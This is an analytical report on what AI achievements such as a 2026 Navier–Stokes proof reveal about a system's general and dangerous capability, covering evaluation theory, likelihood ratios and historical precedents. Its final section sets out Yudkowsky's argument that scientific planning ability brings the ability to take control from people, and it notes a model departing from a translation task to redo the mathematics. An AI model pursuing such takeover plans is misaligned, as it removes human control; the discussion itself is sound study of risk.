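# What success at hard scientific tasks shows about an AI system's general and dangerous capability

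## The question and the terms it needs

In September 2026 the American company OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which contains a proof by its AI agents that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations for fluid motion, can break down in finite time. Earlier that year its rival Anthropic reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) in widely used software.

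The Navier–Stokes question had been open for roughly 90 years, and the people who maintain the software had missed the vulnerabilities, so both results raise the question of what else such systems can do. Some observers conclude that the systems are generally competent, since a system that can settle a question in fluid dynamics can presumably also draft a contract or run a laboratory. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary that predates both results, treats real scientific discovery by an AI as evidence of "true digital intelligence". Other observers conclude that the systems are agents, since working on a proof for days seems to require pursuing an aim, noticing dead ends and starting again. And some conclude that the systems are dangerous, either because they think the systems are competent agents or because they regard the particular skill as a weapon.

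These are separate claims, and one can be true without the others. A chess program can beat every human player but cannot book a restaurant table. A toddler can be persistent in pursuing a biscuit without being very competent at getting it. A printed recipe for a nerve agent has no aims, but it could help someone kill a great many people. The difficulty of a task doesn't settle which of the claims is true, because difficulty depends on who is attempting it. A pocket calculator easily multiplies two twelve-digit numbers, which most people can't do in their heads, but this doesn't suggest that it could prepare a tax return.

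### Capability and performance

Each of the three conclusions is partly a claim about what a system can do, and "can" is hard to define. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define it using an old idea from the philosophy of human abilities. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, summarize the idea: a system has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Performance, by contrast, is what the system did on a particular occasion.

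Harding and Sharadin explain the difference through a man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he is an expert, he may still misjudge a vase in a badly lit room, and if he isn't, he may still judge one correctly in good light by guessing. Even a long run of correct answers can mislead, because he may have seen the same vases before with their labels on, or he may be sorting the battered from the well kept when the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Language models can also be right for the wrong reason. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues showed that a few crude rules explained most of its success, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance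 dropped.

Using the definition does not require believing that a language model has a will. Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at X when the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at X. Their test is that the answer should change only when the question changes in a way that matters for X. Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If the model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 will change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" will not. A model instructed to always output 57 gives the same correct answer to the original question, but it fails the test because it still answers 57 when 23 is replaced with 24.

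An evaluator who follows this account writes many questions, puts them to the model under several sets of conditions (different prompts, tools and settings), discards the answers that were not attempts, and looks for a set of conditions under which the remaining attempts reliably succeed. Finding one such set establishes the capability, but ruling the capability out would require testing every set, which nobody can do. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore rests on a search that may have missed the right prompt or tool.

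Open problems fit this scheme badly because it needs many questions of the same kind, and there is only one Navier–Stokes problem. Harding and Sharadin themselves list novel mathematical discovery among the capabilities that no benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule set in advance) seems able to measure. Someone who wants to generalise from the proof has to decide what kind of task it was: finding singularities in fluid equations, answering open questions in mathematics, doing science, or doing intellectual work at large. The proof supports a claim about fluid equations fairly well, but a claim about all intellectual work much less. Much of the disagreement over such results is about how broad a class of tasks they support claims about.

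### One success, one failure

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, set out several models that AI evaluators could adopt, including a simple one from educational testing of what a single answer shows. A test-taker who has all the skills a question requires still gets it wrong with probability *s*, the "slip". One who lacks them still gets it right with probability *g*, the "guess". By Bayes' rule, a success multiplies the odds that the skills are present by (1 − *s*)/*g*, and a failure multiplies them by *s*/(1 − *g*). Each factor is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

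For a famous open problem, *s* is high, because even excellent mathematicians nearly always fail at it, and *g* is tiny. If, for illustration, *s* is 0.95 and *g* is 0.0001, a success multiplies the odds that the test-taker has the skills by 500, while a failure multiplies them by 0.95, which barely changes them. A success is weaker evidence if it took many attempts. With 10,000 independent attempts, a test-taker without the skills would get the answer at least once about 63% of the time, and the factor for a success would fall from 500 to about 1.6. The chance of producing a long and correct proof by luck is surely far below one in ten thousand, so this second calculation does not show that the Navier–Stokes result is weak evidence. It does explain why an evaluator wants to know how many attempts preceded a success.

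Whether a system has the skills a problem calls for is a different question from how often it would succeed again, and a single result is very little evidence about the second. By the conventional 5% standard, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, and one failure rules out only rates above 95%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a fixed budget of computation. The probability is practically zero for some tasks and above a threshold of reliable success for others. Between these is a band where results vary from one attempt to the next. One success is good evidence that a task's probability is not practically zero, but the task could still be anywhere in that band.

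A model can fail a task for many reasons besides inability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists random variation in the model's output, ambiguous wording in the question, and software that misreads the answer. Harding and Sharadin add testing conditions. Prompts that lead a model to reason step by step improve results on many kinds of task, and just changing how software splits the input into pieces raised language models' scores on a well-known set of abstract puzzles. In such cases, they argue, the model already had the capability, and the method of eliciting it had improved.

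The reliability a capability requires depends on what is at stake. A pilot has to land the aircraft every time, whereas mathematicians need a given proof only once. One success can also be enough to cause harm, so an attacker who can try a thousand times without penalty has little need for a high success rate. Harding and Sharadin remark that with some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, an evaluator may be concerned if the model succeeds in any situation at all.

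### How current systems are built

The systems in this report begin as large language models. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and scores every token that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge, varied body of text and computer code, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the score of the token that actually came next. Because people write about nearly everything, the model learns something about nearly every subject. Developers then apply reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each one (by comparing a final number, running software, or verifying a proof line by line), and training makes the steps that led to success more probable. Developers then build a scaffold around the model, which consists of the software,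 tools, prompts and coordination it needs for a task. A typical scaffold runs a loop in which the model writes a command, the software carries it out and returns the result as new text, and the model continues from there.

Pretraining gives some reason to expect broad ability. Reinforcement learning may produce narrower ability, because it may improve a system only on tasks for which someone has a checker. Both achievements of 2026 are in fields that suit reinforcement learning well, because a computer can verify a formal proof and test whether an exploit works. Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that results from training on another. The question here is whether training in such fields transfers to work that no program can grade.

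A scaffold is the set of tools, reference material and helpers that a model works with, and it can account for much of the result. OpenAI gave its agents a stored copy of the internet and the means to run code. In the group that found the Navier–Stokes proof, about 10,000 agents worked at once and exchanged messages. The company's researchers gave different groups different versions of the problem and passed useful ideas between the groups. A researcher at the company put the cost of the computation at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

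Whether the model itself has the capability depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its core function, which maps tokens to scores, and treat everything else as test conditions. But they allow that a sufficiently complex scaffold in effect creates a new model. On that reading, the proof is evidence about the whole system, and it remains open what a single copy of the model could do on an ordinary budget.

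### Narrow and general, agency and danger

A success is narrow when it is on one kind of task and gives little reason to expect success on other kinds. Someone who memorised a French dictionary might win at Scrabble in Paris without being able to order lunch there, so even a spectacular win would be poor evidence that they could work as an interpreter. General competence is reliable success across many unlike tasks, including kinds that the system was not trained on. The manager of a small hotel shows it when she does the accounts, calms a furious guest, deals with a burst pipe and learns an unfamiliar booking system. Competence can be more or less general, and a system can be far more general than the Scrabble winner but still much less general than the hotel manager.

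Agency is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps in a setting that is not fully specified, learning and correcting errors on the way. Moving an elderly parent to a flat in another city takes agency. There is no set list of steps, and the plan has to change several times, such as when the removal firm cancels or the new landlord wants a document that does not exist. A crossword also takes many steps, but it requires less agency because the grid and the clues fix in advance what counts as progress. The term implies nothing about consciousness or free will.

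A dangerous capability is one that would enable severe harm when combined with the other means the harm requires. For example, someone who can cut a working key from a photograph is a threat to a household only if he also has the photograph, the address and a reason to go there. Judging the danger therefore requires a threat model, which is an account of who would cause a harm, by what steps, and what each step requires. Without a threat model, people tend to call a capability dangerous just because it is impressive.

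The last term, construct validity, is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A written driving test measures knowledge of the rules of the road, and it measures driving ability only to the extent that people who know the rules also drive well. In Harding and Sharadin's example, Kevin's success with Yuan dynasty vases doesn't show that he can judge Ming vases unless the two kinds are similar enough. Carro and colleagues separate two ways a test can go wrong. It lacks internal validity if a flaw in the method produced the result, and external validity if a sound result is a poor guide to how the system behaves elsewhere. They cite Narayanan and Kapoor, who objected to OpenAI's use of professional exams to evaluate GPT-4 because lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Anyone who infers general competence from the proof of a theorem is treating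 the theorem as a test and has to defend its construct validity, even for a problem like Navier–Stokes, which nobody designed to measure anything about its solver.

### The main positions

One school holds that hard science requires a general ability to solve problems, and that a system with that ability is dangerous in itself, whatever its makers want it for. Critics reply that narrow systems keep solving hard problems, so one more solution is weak evidence of generality. RAND's commentary gives AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that transformed the study of protein folding, as the best-known example of a breakthrough that some might attribute to "impressive but narrow computations". The commentary's author, writing more than a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, doubted that a language model would soon make an indisputable discovery. Others hold that danger depends on particular skills and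 on access to the means of using them, however general the system is.

The main disagreement between the general-engine view and the limited-reach view is whether a system that has some abilities will tend to have others too. Someone who thinks danger depends on skills and access doesn't need to settle that question, and can ask which skills a given system has and who can use them.

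## What a solved hard problem shows about its solver

Computers acquired their abilities in a very different order from people, so a system that can prove a hard theorem may still fail at tasks most people find easy. Someone who expects a theorem-proving system to be good at other things is usually reasoning from people. A person who can prove a theorem about fluids can almost certainly also read a bus timetable, cook an egg and notice that a friend is upset. Few people can do the first and nearly everyone can do the rest, so it is natural to assume that anything able to prove the theorem can also do the easier tasks.

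In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has made them so good at it that people don't notice the difficulty. Abstract reasoning is far more recent, and people do it slowly and with many mistakes. How hard a task feels mostly reflects how well evolution prepared people for it, and is a poor guide to how many different abilities it takes. A teenager can clear a dinner table while thinking about something else, though the job includes spotting a half-hidden fork, gripping a wet glass without breaking it and guessing whether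 someone has finished eating.

The paradox describes the computers of the 1980s and isn't a general law. Language models can now hold conversations, which people find easy but computers could not do for decades. Even so, the paradox removes the main reason for believing in the ladder.

### Chess, Go and protein folding

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its engineers had tuned for the game. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had written that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Douglas Hofstadter had guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat every human at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather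 talk about poetry.

Some observers then made Go the test. A Go player has around 250 legal moves per turn, against about 35 in chess, which makes searching through the possibilities impractical. A 1997 New York Times article suggested that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. It used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, which its developers had trained on human games and on games the program played against itself. AlphaGo's design was much cleverer than Deep Blue's, but its abilities were just as limited.

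Biologists had tried for about fifty years to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and many expected this to require deep biological insight. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded for most of the proteins in the field's blind competition, after training on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out. RAND classes protein folding with computational problems that are very hard but well understood.

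In each case, people had pictured how a person would solve the problem, but engineers found another way because the task had a clear score and a huge supply of practice material. These precedents are a biased sample, though, because they are the hard tasks that narrow systems happened to solve. Specialised programs failed to master translation and open-ended conversation for decades, and performance on both improved enormously once developers trained models on text about nearly everything. Some tasks do seem to need breadth, but we can't tell which ones from how hard they are for people.

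In "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes four mistakes people make when judging progress in AI. The first is to treat progress on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The second is to assume that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for machines. DeepMind had described Go as among the most challenging of domains, and Mitchell cites the psychologist Gary Marcus's reply that charades is harder for a machine, since it takes acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking. The third is to describe a program with words such as "understand", which the AI researcher Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", and then believe the description. The last is to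 assume that intelligence is all in the brain and does not depend on having a body and the experience that comes with one.

Mitchell lists bad arguments, but a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Her first point also applies less obviously to a large language model than it did to Deep Blue, because one language model already does a great many things. Whether solving a hard problem is further evidence of generality must depend on something other than the problem's difficulty.

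### The likelihood ratio

The rule for updating on a test-taker's answer applies here too, with "the system is general" and "the system is narrow" as the rival hypotheses:

P(general | success) / P(narrow | success) = P(general) / P(narrow) × P(success | general) / P(success | narrow)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. All the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new system is 20% likely to be general, which gives prior odds of 1 to 4. The system then runs a small hotel for a month without trouble. The evaluator thinks a general system would manage this 30% of the time and a narrow one 1% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 30. The odds become 7.5 to 1, and the probability that the system is general rises to about 88%.

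Now suppose that the system proves a theorem in a field where a computer can check proofs, and that general systems would do this 30% of the time and narrow ones 20%. The ratio is only 1.5, so the odds that the system is general rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and the probability from 20% to about 27%.

A harder theorem is better evidence that its solver is general only if the added difficulty lowers narrow systems' chances of proving it by a larger factor than general systems' chances. If a general system's chance fell from 30% to 0.3% and a narrow system's fell from 20% to 0.2%, the ratio would still be 1.5, and a proof would be no stronger evidence than before.

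How much a solved problem shows about a system's generality depends on what the evaluator means by a narrow system. Deep Blue could not have proved a theorem, so proving any theorem rules out a system that narrow. The more serious alternative is a system that is excellent at mathematics and code but unreliable at most other things. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes such a world, in which models solve the toughest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. A system like that would be about as likely as a general one to solve a famous open problem, so the solution would do little to show which kind of system produced it.

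The prior odds for a language model may still be better than 1 to 4, because the same model that works on a proof can also translate a letter and explain a tax form. Those other tasks are evidence of breadth, but an evaluator who has already counted them in the prior shouldn't count them again when the model proves a theorem.

### How the Navier–Stokes proof came about

The equations for an incompressible fluid are

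∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (its internal friction) and f a force acting on it from outside. The prize question is whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. The official statement, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains, offers four routes to an answer. Two of them, A and B, require a proof that smooth flows last forever. The other two, C and D, require an example of a flow that breaks down, and in these the solver may include an outside force.

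OpenAI's system established C and D. A force makes the task easier in one respect, because the solver can choose a flow that speeds up without limit and then rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it. Ordinarily that force would also become infinite, which the problem doesn't allow. The hard part is to find a flow in which the equation's other terms grow without bound but cancel almost perfectly, so that the remaining force stays smooth. The agents found a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it shrinks. The result left open whether a fluid can break down without an external force.

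OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August 2026. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. It produced the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents working on that problem sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, roughly as much text as a million books. The successful group had around 10,000 agents working at a time. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

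People made a number of decisions along the way:

- They chose the problems, including some easier ones as a warm-up.
- They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to find a breakdown.
- When nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, they moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new solution. This was a breakdown, without any outside force, in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity.
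- They replaced the model with a further-trained version when one became available.
- They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the ideas that they passed between groups, and the group that found the proof had received some.

The follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so by the company's account, nobody supplied a missing piece of mathematics. The decision to drop the other problems was still valuable. If the Euler result took about 50 of the 88 hours, the agents concentrated on Navier–Stokes for less than two days, starting when a person recognised which of several projects was worth pursuing. Without a comparison run in which the agents got only the original problem, we can't tell how much this help contributed.

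### The people who were nearly there

The agents also had much published mathematics to start from. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone and says it follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics), said everyone expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved.

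Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, were close behind. They had spent about a year extending the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the help of language models. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August, when they showed that the Euler equations with an outside force break down. They published hours before OpenAI did, and the rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about them.

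Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI knew more about the pair's approach than it admitted. The pair had kept drafts in Codex, and Understanding AI notes that OpenAI's system took the same broad approach, which Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before it was public. In its announcement, OpenAI conceded that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Hindustan Times reports that the company later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, including through training.

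The dispute affects what we can infer about the solver's ability, as well as who deserves credit. An agent that picks a neglected line of attack out of the whole literature has shown better judgement than one that was given a hint. Even the rumour was a kind of hint, since OpenAI's researchers learned from it that an answer might be within reach.

### What mathematicians have checked

The proof passed Lean's checks, which is strong evidence that the theorem is true. A person still has to confirm that the statement at the top of the code matches the original problem, but after that, no step can be wrong unless the checking software has a bug. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the code compiled as it should and that the community's consensus is that the result is correct.

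Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the 166-page accompanying paper with the Lean code and found that the two don't match. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the code needs *m* + 5, which makes it a weaker claim, and its proof takes a different route. For a bound on the effect of pressure, both the formula and the argument differ between the paper and the code. They conclude that the code doesn't show the paper to be right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

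A model asked to translate a proof into Lean may correct the mathematics as well. In one test, GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof with the right factors. Something similar may have happened with Navier–Stokes. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Astra did some of the mathematics itself, although it was supposed to be translating.

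The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians, and OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the money. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force. As of late November, they had not released a file of numerical data that one key step depends on, so nobody outside the team could fully check the paper.

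Few mathematicians say they have learned much from the September proof. James Maynard of Oxford, another Fields medallist, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) contrasts it with the Euler proof, whose main ideas Buckmaster explained to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. Being hard to understand doesn't make a proof invalid, so this doesn't count against the system's ability to find proofs. But it leaves open whether the system can explain its ideas to people, which most jobs require.

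### A conjecture, an exam and an enzyme

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He had asked how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart, and believed he knew essentially the best arrangement. The model found a better one. According to Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said this was a general model, not fine-tuned for mathematics, and that it worked without human input. If so, the case is better evidence of the model's own ability than the Navier–Stokes proof. Bubeck also said that such problems are harder for people than for machines. He finds it taxing to keep so many things in mind and make them fit together, he said, whereas a model can handle a more elaborate construction.

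The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* objects that the announcement lacked a control. The mathematician Xiao Ma got the same disproof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was publicly available at the time, after telling it that a disproof existed and asking it to produce some profound ideas and develop one. So the ability may not have been new, and perhaps nobody had looked hard enough with the older model. The article also says that OpenAI probably tried many Erdős problems before succeeding with one.

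Success is considerably weaker evidence of generality if a company tries many problems and announces only those its system solves. In the earlier example, a general system had a 30% chance of solving a problem and a narrow one had a 1% chance, giving a likelihood ratio of 30. If the company tries 50 such problems, a general system will almost certainly solve at least one. A narrow system will do so about 39% of the time, if its chances on the problems are independent. The likelihood ratio for at least one success is therefore only about 2.5. Evaluators can prevent this selective reporting by fixing the list of problems and the budget in advance, as researchers have done with other open Erdős problems.

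First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on unpublished problems. Its organisers collect problems that someone has solved privately, so the answers are not on the internet and the AI companies cannot choose the questions. In the second round, in June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers of four AI systems. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. Johnson reports that a few solutions were flawless, others needed minor revisions and some failed, and that one used a different strategy from the human solution and impressed the referees.

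The four systems together solved seven of the ten problems. If each had an independent 26% chance of solving each problem, they would jointly solve about seven, but one system may also have solved all seven. Ten problems is also a small sample. By the usual 95% standard, seven successes are consistent with any joint success rate from about 35% to 93%. First Proof is still the best evidence of the three about reliability in research mathematics because it counts failures, but it is not evidence about anything outside mathematics.

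In the third case, from biology, Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the model started with a large part of the answer, and the relevant question is how likely a much weaker system would have been to finish the job. The dispute over prior work is therefore about what the model discovered, whereas mathematicians can dispute who deserves credit for a proof and still agree that it is valid.

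### What changes the ratio

A narrow system is more likely to succeed when answers can be checked. Checkable answers allow large-scale reinforcement learning, which is part of Gamburd's explanation for why the AI companies' big breakthrough came in mathematics. A checker also discards the system's failures. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* notes that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments before one passes. A system that is wrong 999 times in 1,000 can therefore deliver a result that is certainly right. Medicine and materials science have no comparable checker, so a system that was wrong that often would be useless there. Success in those fields would be better evidence that the system can judge its own work.

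Human direction makes any AI system more likely to solve a hard problem, including a system that couldn't have chosen the approach itself. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers, that he had developed with Claude. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, the next day. By Alpöge's account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The 377 results are less famous than the Riemann proof, but they are probably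 better evidence of what a model does without expert guidance.

A solution can also rely heavily on earlier work. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. This was half of another Millennium problem. The proof, which a committee of five physicists accepted in November, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that if there had been ten Balabans, the work would have been finished by the 1990s. He knows of no such foundation for the other half of the problem, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If an AI system solved that half soon, it would be much stronger evidence of originality than the first proof was.

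The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a stricter test, which Gamburd describes. A prover is given a deep conjecture as its author first stated it, with no outside data or theory, and must determine whether it is true. Sarnak expects the prover to fail, because people proved such results only after building whole theories to think with. The test would certainly remove the benefit of prior work, but failing it may not show that a prover is narrow, since a human mathematician who had never read any mathematics would fail it too.

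Large-scale search can replace insight. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers observed in August 2026 that AI successes in mathematics had mostly been counterexamples, which the systems found through wide knowledge and a readiness to explore paths that people would dismiss as unpromising. He would be more impressed by proofs whose methods are surprising at first but seem natural in hindsight. The Navier–Stokes proof, which came a few weeks later, is also a counterexample, since it disproves the claim that smooth flows always stay smooth. But Gamburd argues that the construction it derives from, which repeats one step infinitely many times, is analysis rather than search. Until someone can explain which ideas in the 166-page proof were essential, it will be hard to say how much of the agents' success came from insight and how much from a budget that NPR puts at $6–10 million for this problem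 alone.

Success in mathematics is least informative about an AI system's ability to do physical experiments. An agent can test a thousand lemmas in the time it takes to grow one culture of bacteria, and more computing doesn't make the bacteria grow faster. Experiments also produce contaminated samples and ambiguous readings, and someone has to decide what to do about them. In the study of fluids, even a major mathematical result can have little effect on physical testing. Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s blockbuster mathematics proof mean for the real world?*, asked engineers what the Navier–Stokes result would change for them, and Justin Beroz, who runs a company specialising in turbulence, answered "not much". He said that developing a new aircraft can take ten years and cost $30 billion, and that roughly half of that goes on physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests because the available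 software can't predict airflow well enough.

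## The argument that hard science requires a dangerous general problem-solver

Solving a problem is strong evidence that an AI system is general only if a narrow system would probably have failed. On one influential view, narrow systems fail at all sufficiently hard science, so any system that succeeds must be general and also dangerous. In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this view in an online debate with Richard Ngo, who doubted it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone. Ngo had worked on AI safety at DeepMind. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares moderated the debate.

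Yudkowsky never set the argument out in one place, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Sufficiently hard science requires a search through possible plans for one of the few that lead to a very improbable outcome.
2. The machinery that does this searching is not specific to science.
3. The same machinery can find plans for steering the world, including plans for taking control of it from people.
4. So developers can't push an AI system's scientific ability very far without also giving it the ability to take over.

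The conclusion is about what the system could do. Whether it would try depends on its goals, which Yudkowsky addresses in separate arguments. He also objected whenever Ngo's summaries made the premises sound like laws. In his view, someone who really understood minds could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5, and could presumably build a brilliant scientist that is helpless at everything else. He was predicting what current training methods would produce first, before anyone understood minds that well.

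### Whether hard science needs a search for plans

Yudkowsky uses "search" to mean finding an input whose result gets a high score. A structural engineer does this when she sketches a bridge, works out how much weight it would bear and changes the sketch until it would bear enough. Nearly all arrangements of steel and concrete would collapse, so a bridge that carries traffic is very unlikely unless something has searched for it. The search doesn't have to be conscious. Yudkowsky's example is a cat, which can catch mice in many different surroundings without, as far as anyone knows, imagining a plan. Evolution and the cat's own failures have adjusted its brain until its movements tend to catch mice.

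In notes that follow the Ngo and Yudkowsky dialogue, Soares compares a good plan to a laser, which is powerful because its light waves line up. If someone trades five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, the steps work against each other, and the trader loses an orange. A plan for a company that would succeed in almost any market can't have such flaws and must include ways of beating competitors the planner has never heard of. Soares finds such a plan alarming whatever produced it, because it would keep working when people got in the way. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly locates the problem in "the actual raw difficulty of the search" rather than in an AI that decides or acts.

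Ngo replied that AI had already met several "grand challenges" without the generality that people had expected them to need: chess, Go, the video games StarCraft and Dota, and protein folding. He expected this trend to continue until after AI systems were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many types of scientific research. According to a later summary of the debate by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, Yudkowsky's answer was that long lists of shallow heuristics probably won't scale far enough to do alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend) better than humans.

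Four of the five items on Ngo's list are games, so the list is weak evidence about science as a whole. Yudkowsky agreed that narrow systems can outperform humans at quite a few tasks. When Ngo asked him what separates a superhuman chess player from a system that could colonise the galaxy, he said part of the answer was the ability to learn new domains. For example, humans can breathe underwater with equipment and fly into space, though they did not evolve to do either.

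Protein folding is some evidence against Yudkowsky's argument. By his own account, he could have predicted in 2008 that a superintelligence would solve it, but not that a system well short of human generality would do so by 2021. There was an easier route than the one he had in mind, and the same could be true of other problems that now seem to need a general planner. Yudkowsky allowed for this possibility. One of the "miracles" he considered more plausible was that training might produce a system that designs tiny machines by combining huge numbers of shallow patterns, without learning enough to understand the larger world with people in it.

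The two men also disagreed about how far shallow patterns can go. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was mostly a mass of shallow patterns. Ngo thought memorising patterns and general intelligence lay on a continuous spectrum, because a system that has to memorise enough patterns does better by working out what lies behind them. He admitted he had moved towards this view only after seeing the GPT models succeed, so their success is weaker evidence for it.

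Yudkowsky and Ngo did agree that shallow learning can be recognised by giving a model a problem slightly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. Yudkowsky wanted to use the example of a model that might learn to calculate 27 × 18 but still be unable to find the area of a rectangle measuring 27 metres by 18. He conceded that Codex, a 2021 OpenAI model that wrote code, had already shown these two skills to be very close together. This gave Ngo's spectrum a little support, since Codex had the same basic design as the models Yudkowsky considered shallow.

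### Whether the machinery is shared

A system that drives red cars well can almost certainly drive blue ones, even if it has never encountered one, because colour doesn't affect the driving. A developer could perhaps train it to refuse blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them. Yudkowsky thinks that proving theorems, chipping flint handaxes and manipulating people have much in common, and that people who don't know what these abilities consist of will imagine they are more separate than they are.

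Yudkowsky's main evidence is the human brain. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could make tools and outwit each other, and the resulting brains could also prove theorems and build nuclear power stations. The brain has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex". Yudkowsky adds that the economist Robin Hanson once argued against him that AI would need separate training for many specific domains. GPT-3 then handled many kinds of text with a single, fairly simple design, and generalised more than even Yudkowsky had argued AI would.

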